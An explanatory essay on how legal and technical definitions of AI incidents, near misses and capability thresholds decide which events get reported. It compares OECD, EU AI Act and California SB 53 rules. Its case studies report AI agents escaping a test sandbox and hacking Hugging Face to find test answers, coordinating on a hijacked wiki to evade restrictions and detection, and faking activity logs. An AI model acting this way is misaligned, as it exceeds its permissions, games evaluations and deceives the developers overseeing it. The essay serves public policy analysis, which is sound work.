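# How definitions of AI incidents and capability thresholds shape which evidence counts

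## What a definition does to evidence

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. For example, a chatbot may give dangerous medical advice that a patient follows, or an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) may delete a company's files. Governments, companies and researchers collect such events to learn what goes wrong and how often. To catch problems before they cause harm, AI developers also test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and compare the results with limits they have published in advance. Both kinds of work require people to define beforehand which events count as incidents, how much ability counts as dangerous and which losses count as a risk. Readers of the resulting incident reports and test summaries see mostly what fitted those definitions.

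### Incidents, thresholds and risks

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) supplied much of the vocabulary. The paper, written for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the harms that make an event an AI incident: injury to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to one of these harms, so a near miss, which could have caused harm but did not, counts as a hazard.

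The AI Incident Database, a public collection with human reviewers, defines incidents differently. Its definition, quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), covers any "alleged harm or near harm event", so the database includes near misses as incidents. Anyone comparing incident totals from the two sources has to allow for this before reading anything else into the difference.

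The OECD's definitions create no duty to report, and each country may choose which incidents and hazards to address. Laws that do require reporting use narrower terms. SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires reports of a "critical safety incident", and the EU AI Act requires reports of a "serious incident". Sidhu and colleagues point out that neither law defines "incident" on its own.

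A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or restrict a model. Developers publish their thresholds, and the response to each, in documents called safety frameworks. According to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, a model that reaches a threshold warrants deeper inspection and in some cases stronger safeguards. The brief compares capability thresholds with two main alternatives. A compute threshold is based on the number of calculations used to train a model, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to what the model can do. A risk threshold limits the estimated likelihood and size of harm. This is closest to what matters, but AI lacks the accident history that aviation regulators use to make such estimates. By early 2025, capability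 thresholds had become the usual compromise.

Perset and Aranda define risk as a function of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences. An explosion at a chemical plant is a greater risk if the plant is in a densely populated area. Legal definitions usually also limit which consequences count. SB 53 deals only with "catastrophic risk". The statute (unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires large developers to publish how they define thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use. If a harm falls outside "catastrophic risk", the law does not oblige a developer to set a threshold for it or to test for it.

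### Who writes the definitions and who uses them

Developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI write their own safety frameworks, so they choose the thresholds they test their own models against. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents. New York has adopted California's definition in its RAISE Act, and Illinois has a similar law, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting tougher law* (2026). The European Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. The OECD works on terminology and runs a monitor of incidents and hazards. Public databases such as the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository accept reports from anyone. Outside evaluators such as the nonprofit METR test models or check developers' claims,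 but they depend on the developers' cooperation. A METR employee told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, as CalMatters reported in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

### From the definition to the record

Sidhu and colleagues observe that the definition of an incident affects what people monitor, report, classify and investigate. A company decides what to watch for, records some of what it notices and reports some of what it records. Journalists, researchers and legislators then treat those reports as the evidence. Events can drop out at each step, and readers cannot recover them from the reports.

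Evidence is first lost in monitoring, because automated monitors detect only the patterns that somebody has specified. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents, and that figure covers only incidents that somebody eventually noticed. Near misses are more likely to go unrecorded. Mature high-risk industries routinely collect them as part of detection, but AI has no widely adopted equivalent. The paper also surveys the published frameworks of eleven developers. Six explicitly described monitoring their models' outputs, and only Microsoft and NVIDIA described a way to attribute outputs further downstream, though the companies may do more internally than they publish.

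Definitions also affect how events are recorded. An engineer who sees something odd has to decide whether it is a software fault, a false alarm or an incident, and a later search for incidents will miss an event filed as a software fault. Public databases can miss events that get no publicity. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, explain that the OECD's monitor was then finding its cases in reputable media outlets, with open submissions planned for later, so an event that no such outlet had covered could not appear in it. The AIAAIC Repository's definition covers only an event that "becomes public".

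Reporting rules narrow the record further. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but the duty covers only models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law encourages but does not require reports about other models. The state's reporting form must ask for the date, a short description, whether the incident involved internal use, and why it qualifies. A developer that decides an event does not qualify files no report, and this duty does not require it to explain the decision. Members of the public may also report incidents, but only those they know about.

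Readers outside the Office of Emergency Services will see even less, because the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. That report can cover only events that somebody noticed, classified as critical safety incidents and submitted.

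Some of the missing events become known outside the chain, because victims complain, employees talk to journalists, and companies sometimes publish accounts that no law requires. Spectacular events are far more likely to become known this way than dull ones.

### Ten events at an invented company

Suppose a company sells a chatbot and an AI agent, and ten things go wrong in three months. Suppose also that the law in its country makes an event reportable if it satisfies three clauses. The harm clause requires that harm actually occurred. The location clause requires that customers were using the system, which excludes tests and the company's own internal work. The severity clause requires a death, an injury that needs hospital treatment, or a loss above $1 million.

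| Event | Harm occurred? | In use by customers? | Severe harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot recommends a wrong dose, and a user spends two nights in hospital | yes | yes | yes |
| A customer's agent deletes a database, which costs $40,000 to restore | yes | yes | no |
| The chatbot invents a criminal record for a job applicant, who loses an offer | yes | yes | no |
| A fraudster uses the chatbot to cheat twelve people of $9,000 in all | yes | yes | no |
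| An agent escapes from a security test and breaks into another firm, which spends $2 million on repairs | yes | no | yes |
| An agent working for the company's own engineers destroys a week of research | yes | no | no |
| A customer's agent orders a $3 million transfer to the wrong account, and a bank clerk stops it | no | yes | no |
| An agent under test switches off the log of its own actions, with no further effect | no | no | no |
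| The chatbot's filter against weapons questions fails for six hours, and nobody asks one | no | yes | no |
| An internal agent leaves passwords in an open folder, and an engineer removes them unread | no | no | no |
| **Events left after each clause in turn** | **6** | **4** | **1** |

The company can truthfully state that it had one reportable incident. Six of the ten events involved agents, but the reportable one involved the chatbot, so the mix of events has changed as well as the number. A researcher who collected such reports from many companies could conclude that agents cause few problems.

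The running totals are a poor guide to how much each clause matters. Deleting the harm clause would restore none of the four events it appears to remove, because the severity clause also requires harm. Deleting the location clause would raise the count from one to two, and deleting the severity clause would raise it to four. To include the misdirected transfer and the failed filter, legislators would have to rewrite both the harm and severity clauses to cover what could plausibly have happened. A successful campaign against a single clause may therefore produce no new reports.

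If the company logged all ten events and applied the clauses only when deciding which to report, a regulator could ask for the nine missing ones after a change in the law. But if its engineers logged only what looked reportable, the company would have no records of those nine to hand over.

### Reportable incidents and incidents

In 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. California said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). Three of the law's four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm, and legislators narrowed them on purpose. A California State Assembly committee's analysis of the bill lists an amendment that limited certain categories to events "that actually result in harm".

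Governor Gavin Newsom then ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (quoted by Jefferson Public Radio). His November announcement of the results, carried in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. It used "incidents" in the everyday sense. The Hugging Face breach matches the announcement's description but was not reportable under the statute.

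A company might state that it had no reportable incidents in any of four situations: nothing went wrong, something went wrong but nobody noticed, the company noticed an event that did not meet the definition, or it noticed one that did and failed to report it. Only the last breaks the law, and readers cannot tell from the statement which occurred.

### Definitions for different purposes

A definition is wrong if it defeats the purpose it was written for, but even one that serves that purpose well may be of little use to a reader with a different purpose. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists the policy goal first among seven dimensions on which reporting systems differ. Others include who reports, how far a risk must have materialised, and what happens after a report.

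The misdirected $3 million transfer shows how much the right definition depends on its purpose. A court assigning liability needs a boundary that a company can apply in advance and a judge can check afterwards. Actual loss is a good boundary for this, and it excludes the transfer because nobody lost anything. The transfer is still valuable for public learning, since the next bank clerk may be less attentive. The company's own staff need a third kind of definition for triage, the quick sorting of alerts by urgency. They should treat the transfer as an emergency until the clerk stops it, even though they don't yet know whether it will cause harm. A triage definition therefore has to be broad enough to let in false alarms, but not more than staff can check.

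The industry's case for narrow legal definitions rests on this difference. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum argues that broad reporting duties would bury serious events among trivial ones, and that companies would interpret vague duties differently. It says near misses generally belong in voluntary channels, where companies will speak more freely if sharing does not trigger a legal duty to report. The worry about volume is reasonable, although it comes from the companies that would have to file the reports. The Forum's own voluntary channel started among its members, and sharing with governments is still exploratory. A near miss shared there may make members' models safer without adding to the public evidence.

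SB 53 is harder to defend on these grounds because it has more than one purpose. The law carries civil penalties, which favour a narrow and certain definition. But its findings also state that incident reports should keep authorities promptly informed of "ongoing and emerging risks", and the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a way to generate evidence for future policy. If the law is meant to generate evidence, leaving out a break-in by escaped agents is a fault in the definition, whatever its merits as a trigger for fines.

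## How much harm an event must cause to be an incident

Like SB 53, most official definitions of an AI incident leave out events that have caused no harm. They differ on how severe the harm must be, and some count it only if it came about in a particular way.

### The OECD's definitions

Under the OECD's definition, an event that leads to any harm on Perset and Aranda's list is an AI incident, even if the harm is slight. The OECD also defines a serious AI incident, which requires a death or serious harm to someone's health, a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of human rights or of the legal duties that protect them, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment.

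Both incident definitions include harm that a system causes indirectly. If a doctor chooses the wrong treatment because a system misread a scan, the patient's injury counts.

The OECD's low harm threshold for ordinary incidents places no burden on companies, because the OECD doesn't require anyone to report them. Lawmakers who attach deadlines and fines to a definition have set higher thresholds.

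### The four harms in the EU AI Act

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, an incident or malfunction is serious if it directly or indirectly causes at least one of four harms: (a) a death or serious harm to a person's health, (b) a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, (c) an infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or (d) serious harm to property or the environment. *AI Act incident notification* points out that the Act's phrase "any of the following" means that none of these harms ranks above the others. The list closely resembles the OECD's definition of a serious incident, but it omits harm to communities and does not require an infringement of fundamental rights to be serious.

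The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would largely restore the seriousness requirement missing from point (c). The draft covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers. Under its reading of point (c), companies would report only infringements that significantly interfere with fundamental rights on a large scale. They would have to report a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity, but probably not a chatbot that invents a criminal record for one applicant, however serious the harm to that applicant.

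Point (a) is broad. In the draft, it includes temporary impairment of a bodily function, psychological illness that prevents ordinary daily activities, and any condition that requires a hospital stay. Point (b) is narrow because a disruption must be both serious and irreversible. The draft's examples include the destruction of specialised equipment that is not readily available and the loss of patient records that nobody can reliably restore. A two-day power cut across a large city might not qualify under point (b) if engineers fully repaired the grid, but it could qualify under point (a) if people fell seriously ill. Under point (d), property damage is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose. The repair should also cost more than 5% of the purchase price, although the cost is not the deciding factor.

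The draft considers potential harm in one place. A disruption of infrastructure is serious if it "might result in an imminent threat to life", even if nobody dies. But the disruption must have happened, so an agent that comes within one command of shutting down a power station and fails would not meet this criterion.

### California's four categories

In California, how the harm came about matters as much as its size. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, lists four categories of critical safety incident. Two of them require death or bodily injury: unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs) and loss of control of a model. Even a minor injury, such as a broken finger, would be enough.

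Another category covers harm from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", for which the statute sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Financial loss can therefore make an event reportable even if no one is injured, but on the natural reading only if the loss exceeds $1 billion.

The remaining category requires no harm. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and it must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The category does not cover a model that lies to a customer or one that breaks through its restrictions without deceiving anyone. The statute sets no figure for how large an increase in risk must be to count as material.

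These categories leave out some very harmful events. Suppose a patient dies after a chatbot recommends a fatal dose of a medicine. The death satisfies point (a) of the EU definition, but it fits none of the Californian categories, because nobody tampered with the weights, the developer did not lose control of the model, and one death is not a catastrophe under the statute. If an agent escapes its developer's control and steals $100 million without physically injuring anyone, the loss is below $1 billion, so the theft is reportable only if the agent also deceived its developer in the way the statute describes.

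According to Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect at the start of 2027, use essentially the same definition but give developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. The shorter deadline will bring some reports in sooner but does not widen the set of events companies must report. Sidhu and colleagues describe an earlier version of the RAISE Act that used a different test, with thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

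### Reporting deadlines

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the type of harm. The provider of a high-risk system must report to the national authorities as soon as it has established that the system probably caused the incident, and at most 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which is unlawful conduct that harms the collective interests of people in several member states. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

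Two days is often too short to find out whether damage is irreversible. In its draft, the Commission therefore tells companies that are still unsure to file an initial report. Some of these reports will cover disruptions that engineers later fully repair, so the short deadline will lead companies to report a few events that the definition excludes.

Different rules cover developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the category that includes the most capable models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55, which requires these developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days. A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for developers who sign it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) gives these as two to 15 days,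 depending on severity, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

California ordinarily gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents, and three of the four categories of incident require harm, so the rule mostly helps to prevent further injuries. If an escaped model endangers lives but has not yet hurt anyone, the developer has no duty under this rule unless the deception category applies.

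The law sets no deadline for reporting an event outside the definition. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a portal for Medicare statistics, and then wrote to a general public inbox. They judge that no breakout by an AI agent has yet clearly met the definition that the three American states use.

### The German developers' wiki

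In 2026, thousands of AI agents used DseWiki, an almost abandoned German-language wiki for programmers, as a message board. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen reconstructed the episode from the wiki's public edit history. They conclude in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* that the agents were working on timed web-search questions inside OpenAI. The agents were supposed only to read websites, but they found a way to write to the wiki and used it to share answers, pool results and exchange methods of getting around their restrictions.

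The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, and almost all their edits came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI uses. Bénin Web TV's *OpenAI : l’UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné* reports that OpenAI later acknowledged that agents had used wiki-type sites as improvised message boards, but disputed some of the researchers' interpretations.

The researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents between 11 May and 2 July, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026). But their own page lists about 17,000 edits and more than 3,700 names that the agents gave themselves. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week after 16 June and stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst at the beginning of July, according to the timeline in Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating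 via public wikis* (2026).

The known harm was small. Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* reports that for five days the wiki's administrator deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. Nine times, the agents replaced the front page with their own links and the administrator restored it. The wiki had received only 20 edits in the previous decade, so few people are likely to have noticed. The agents also tried to exploit security flaws in the site. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI использовали чужой сайт для обмена способами обхода ограничений*, which relays reporting by Reuters, cites a security researcher at King's College London who considered this attempted hacking. OpenAI disputed that.

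The episode was at least a hazard under the OECD's definitions, because agents that teach one another to evade restrictions could plausibly do something worse. It was arguably also an incident, because the agents defaced a website, its administrator lost several days of work, and the OECD sets no minimum for harm to property or communities. The AI Incident Database accepts near harm, so it could include the episode whether or not it meets the OECD's definition of an incident.

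The EU definition probably excludes the wiki episode, because nobody was injured, an almost disused wiki is not critical infrastructure, and the administrator could undo the damage. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026), an article for a training firm, also puts the episode below the Act's threshold. One could argue that it was a cybersecurity breach, and Fischer and Presta say that Commission guidelines count such breaches as serious incidents. But the guidelines are not binding, and an attempt to exploit a flaw is not necessarily a breach. Lawyers disagree even about the much more damaging attack on Hugging Face. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably does not cover it, while *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) holds that it was reportable.

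In California, only the deception category could apply. The agents got around their developer's controls, and their messages discussed how to avoid detection. It is less clear that they used deceptive techniques against OpenAI itself, or that sharing answers to search questions demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could therefore disagree about whether to report the episode. The same would be true in New York and Illinois.

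| Definition | Least harm that qualifies | Time to report | Does the wiki episode qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD hazard | None, if harm was plausible | No duty | Yes |
| OECD incident | Any harm on the list | No duty | Arguably |
| EU serious incident | Serious harm to one person's health, or one of the other three harms | 2, 10 or 15 days for high-risk systems; "without undue delay" for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Probably not |
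| California critical safety incident | None for deception of the developer; otherwise bodily injury or a catastrophe | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Probably not |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Essentially as in California | 72 hours | Probably not |

Classifying the episode as an incident would have made a large difference to when it was reported. The researchers found that computers registered to OpenAI began visiting the wiki on 21 June, apparently because staff had noticed the activity. If OpenAI discovered the episode that day and it had qualified as an incident in California, the company would have had to report it by 6 July. A 72-hour limit would have required a report by 24 June. The public learned of the episode on 4 September, when the researchers published their findings.

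OpenAI sent the European Commission an incident report all the same. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed this on 7 September and said officials were examining the report, but he would not say when it had arrived. The report does not establish that the episode was a serious incident. The Commission has said that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a company in doubt risks little by doing it. Staying silent may be riskier, since the Commission's powers to enforce these rules began on 2 August.

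A missing report also doesn't establish that an event fell below the threshold. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that, in a different security incident known as RubyGems, OpenAI had been in contact with the AI Office but had filed no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*). According to the article, the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. Infobae reports that OpenAI has since said it will develop standards for when and how to report such events. Until regulators settle the question, much of what they receive depends on the company's own judgement.

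### Near misses in aviation

Aviation regulators use the term "serious incident" for almost the opposite set of events. Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the international rules for investigating air accidents, defines an accident as an event that kills or seriously injures someone or causes major damage to the aircraft. A serious incident is an event whose circumstances indicate that an accident was highly likely. According to a note in the annex, the two differ only in their result.

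Suppose a controller clears one airliner to land on a runway where another is waiting, and the landing pilot sees the other plane and pulls up with a few metres to spare. Aviation investigators would treat this as a serious incident. If an AI system had given the clearance, the near collision would not be a serious incident under the AI Act, because it hurt nobody and damaged nothing.

The argument for counting near misses as incidents is that luck can decide whether a mistake causes harm. An air traffic controller's mistake is the same whether or not the pilot looks up in time to avoid a collision, and investigators can learn the same lesson from it. Near misses are also more common than accidents, so people who study them can find a fault before it kills anyone. This matters most where the worst outcome is very bad, because a regulator who starts collecting evidence only after a catastrophe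 is too late to prevent it.

The European Commission's stated aims support the same conclusion, because the first purpose its draft gives for incident reporting is an early warning system for potentially harmful patterns. A system that collects only completed harms can warn that a fault may recur, but it will miss faults that have not yet done damage.

The NIS2 Directive, the EU's general cybersecurity law, already counts some potential harm. An incident is significant under the directive if it has caused severe operational disruption or "is capable of causing" it, so hospitals, energy companies and others must notify the authorities of some events that did little damage. The Commission's draft explains how these notifications relate to the AI Act, and it carries over only incidents that actually caused severe and irreversible disruption.

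Aviation is an imperfect model, though, because its investigators have a long record of accidents and know how two aircraft on one runway come to collide. Some AI events are as easy to judge, such as the misdirected $3 million transfer described earlier, where the loss was one step away. The wiki episode is much harder, because nobody can say which accident the agents nearly caused or how probable it was. A legislature that copied only aviation's "high probability" test would therefore still miss it. Aviation also has a broader category of plain incidents, for events that affect or could affect the safety of a flight, and the wiki episode would fit more easily into an AI equivalent of that.

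### Objections to counting near misses

The most common objection to a low harm threshold is the number of reports it would produce. The European Commission describes the restriction to serious incidents as a filter, without which authorities could receive information that requires no action or attention. AI companies already have this problem internally. Sidhu and colleagues note that automated monitors can produce large numbers of alerts for staff to sort and check, and that this burden may grow as systems expand. If every failed filter and blocked request counted as a near miss, one popular chatbot could generate thousands of reports.

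This is a good argument against a duty to report every near miss separately, but a weak one against a narrower duty. Legislators could require individual reports only for events that came close to causing death, serious injury or a very large loss, and accept periodic totals for the rest. SB 53 already uses periodic reporting for large developers' summaries of risk from internal use, which are due every three months by default. The known numbers are also small. Newsom's announcement referred to dozens of escapes from test environments, and a modest team of officials could read reports on that many. A legal duty would also bring in events that companies have kept to themselves. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of these there are, which is a reason to collect them.

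Another objection is that near misses have no clear boundary. With enough imagination, one can connect almost any software fault to a disaster, and two careful lawyers could disagree about whether that disaster was plausible. Sidhu and colleagues list the boundary between realised incidents and near misses among the field's open questions.

Definitions based on harm are also imprecise. DLA Piper (2025) describes many of the terms in the EU definition as undefined or vague, and says industry has widely criticised them for causing confusion. "Serious" and "irreversible" are as open to argument as "plausible". The Commission has tried to reduce the uncertainty by listing examples, as aviation regulators do for near misses. Annex 13 lists typical serious incidents, such as near collisions and landings on a closed runway.

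A similar list for AI could include an agent that gains unauthorised access to an outside computer, or a harmful and irreversible action that a person stops at the last step. Engineers can check whether such things happened without estimating probabilities. But lists go out of date. Few people writing one in 2025 would have thought to include agents leaving notes for one another on an abandoned wiki, so legislators would also need a general clause and a way to revise the examples.

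Near misses could still dilute attention, even if officials had time to read every report. If a blocked transfer and a death carry the same label, the public learns less from the label, and a rising total may mean only that companies have become more careful about reporting. The AI Incident Database is exposed to this problem because its definition combines harm and near harm. The OECD's vocabulary avoids it by separating hazards from incidents. A law could also put near misses in a separate category, with a longer deadline and lower penalties, and officials could publish the two totals side by side.

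A harm requirement also doesn't reliably direct attention to the most important events. Under the Commission's reading of Article 3(49), an event that keeps one patient in hospital for an extra night counts as a serious incident, but an AI agent's failed attempt to shut down a power station does not. The hospital case deserves a report, but a regulator who has time to investigate only one of them should probably choose the power station.

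## Whether events in testing and internal use count

Developers test a new model before they release it, and their engineers may already be using it in their own work. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models. Developers' internal models will mostly be more capable than their public ones and may run with fewer safeguards. A definition that counts only events after release leaves out the period when a company's strongest model may have the weakest safeguards.

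Several companies have had serious events during testing or internal use. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test run. Fischer and Presta report that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only because *The Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment. Whether a company must report such an event depends partly on where and when it happened, and the rules on this differ between California and the EU.

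### California's exception for evaluations

Under SB 53, a critical safety incident can involve a model that customers cannot use. The California Legislature defined catastrophic risk to include risks from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. The state's reporting form also includes a question about internal use, which would be pointless if internal events never counted. Release does matter for transparency reports, which a developer must publish when it deploys a new model. Giving a model to an outside laboratory mainly for evaluation is not deployment, but incidents during that evaluation can still be reportable.

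The law's only exception for testing is in the deception category. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it occurs "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This exception is reasonable because a developer may build a test in which a model can reach its goal only by lying about what it has done. If the model lies, the developer has learned what it wanted to know and nobody is worse off. If the law made every such lie reportable, the company that tested most carefully would file the most reports, and its competitors would have a reason to test less.

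The exception is narrow because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer in order to subvert its controls or monitoring. A test of a model's chemistry knowledge is not designed to elicit that deception, so a model that tampers with its monitoring during the test could still cause a reportable incident.

In some cases, the text supports more than one reading. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that in April 2026 a researcher asked an early version of Mythos, an Anthropic model, to escape from an isolated system and send a message back. The model did so, and then built a route to the wider internet. If it had deceived Anthropic during that last step, a lawyer for the company could argue that the whole episode took place in the context of an evaluation designed to make the model break out. A regulator could answer that the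 evaluation was designed to elicit only what the researcher had asked for.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. To measure this accurately, it turned off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. It ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models escaped, inferred that Hugging Face might be storing the test answers, and broke into its systems to look for them. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the sandbox.

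The attack began on 9 July, and Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI said on 21 July that the agents were its own. METR later found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack, Mission Local reports.

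The OECD's definition includes events in an AI system's development, so the breach can count even though it happened during a test. It was an incident if breaking into a company's servers harms the company's property, which few people would deny. The AI Incident Database could include the breach whether or not it harmed property.

California's definition is harder to apply. Nobody was hurt, and no public estimate of the damage comes near $1 billion, so only the deception category could cover the breach. Arnold and Llerena, both lawyers, considered that category's elements one by one.

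They thought the models might have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, because the models bypassed its restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen information. But the models might also have been using every available means to solve a task, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide their actions. More evidence came out in late August. Mission Local, drawing on the published investigations, reports that the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Faked logs are strong evidence of deception, because developers rely on logs to see what their models have done.

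The exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply. As far as Arnold and Llerena could tell, OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill on a set task in a controlled environment, and had not meant to elicit deception or attack a real company.

The remaining element requires the episode to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and Arnold and Llerena consider it the most difficult. Autonomous hacking can make an agent's actions more dangerous, but so can most improvements in ability. Because this breach caused no injuries and limited financial loss, they see only a distant connection between it and mass casualties or billion-dollar damage.

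That reading is reasonable but open to dispute. The statute's list of conduct that can make up a catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evasion of the developer's control, and OpenAI's agents did both. The damage was not on the scale of a catastrophe, but the deception category requires only an increase in risk. The statute also sets no baseline for measuring that increase. The breach revealed a much higher risk than OpenAI had expected of its models before the test, but that risk may have been little higher than that of other models of similar ability.

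California's officials have taken the narrower view. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Mission Local does not quote him saying which element was missing, and he spoke before METR published its findings. A spokesperson later told the newspaper that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't explain why this incident was not reportable.

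### What the press said about the exception

The statute's exception for evaluations applies only to the deception category of incidents, and only when the evaluation is designed to elicit deception. KQED and Mission Local both described the law inaccurately. KQED wrote that it "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running", and Mission Local wrote that the reporting duty covers a limited set of incidents "that happen outside of an evaluation".

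If the escaped agents had disabled a hospital's computers and a patient had died, OpenAI would have had to report the event as a loss of control that caused a death, even though it began in a test.

Both outlets may still be right that OpenAI had no duty to report the breach, but the reason matters to anyone who wants to change the law. If legislators deleted the exception because of these accounts, the Hugging Face breach would probably still not have to be reported, because it caused no bodily injury and its connection to a catastrophe would still be disputed.

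A legal nonprofit has also sued OpenAI over the breach under California's computer crime law, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. The state's attorney general has announced his own investigation. The suit and the investigation may bring out evidence that the reporting law did not require OpenAI to provide.

### The EU's exemption for research and testing

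The EU AI Act has a much broader exemption than California's law. MLex (2026) quotes it as covering "research, testing and development" of AI systems and models that companies have not yet placed on the market or put into service. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Because the exemption applies to the whole Act, the events it covers fall outside the law regardless of how much harm they caused.

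The European Parliament's *EU AI Act* describes the exemption's aim as supporting innovation by letting companies develop and test general-purpose models before public release. The exemption does the public little harm when a test stays inside a laboratory, because outsiders face no direct danger from the test and the Act will apply if the company later sells the model.

Applying the Act to an event in testing also reveals a mismatch in its terms. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system", as DLA Piper quotes it. But Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document and report serious incidents. A model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs, while a system is a product or tool built around a model, such as a chatbot or an agent that can run programs.

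The two provisions work together reasonably well after release. If a hospital buys a diagnostic system built on OpenAI's model and the system harms a patient, the incident is attributed to the system, and OpenAI, as the model's provider, must report the relevant information it holds. The division is less clear in an internal test, where the developer has made both the model and the system and may have released only one of them.

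OpenAI's agents, for example, ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful model, according to Arnold and Llerena, who call only the more powerful model unreleased. MLex refers to "unreleased models" in the plural. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI could not easily claim that the model itself was exempt. It could still argue that the agents were a separate, unreleased system because they ran with the usual filters switched off.

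### OpenAI's report and the AI Office's questions

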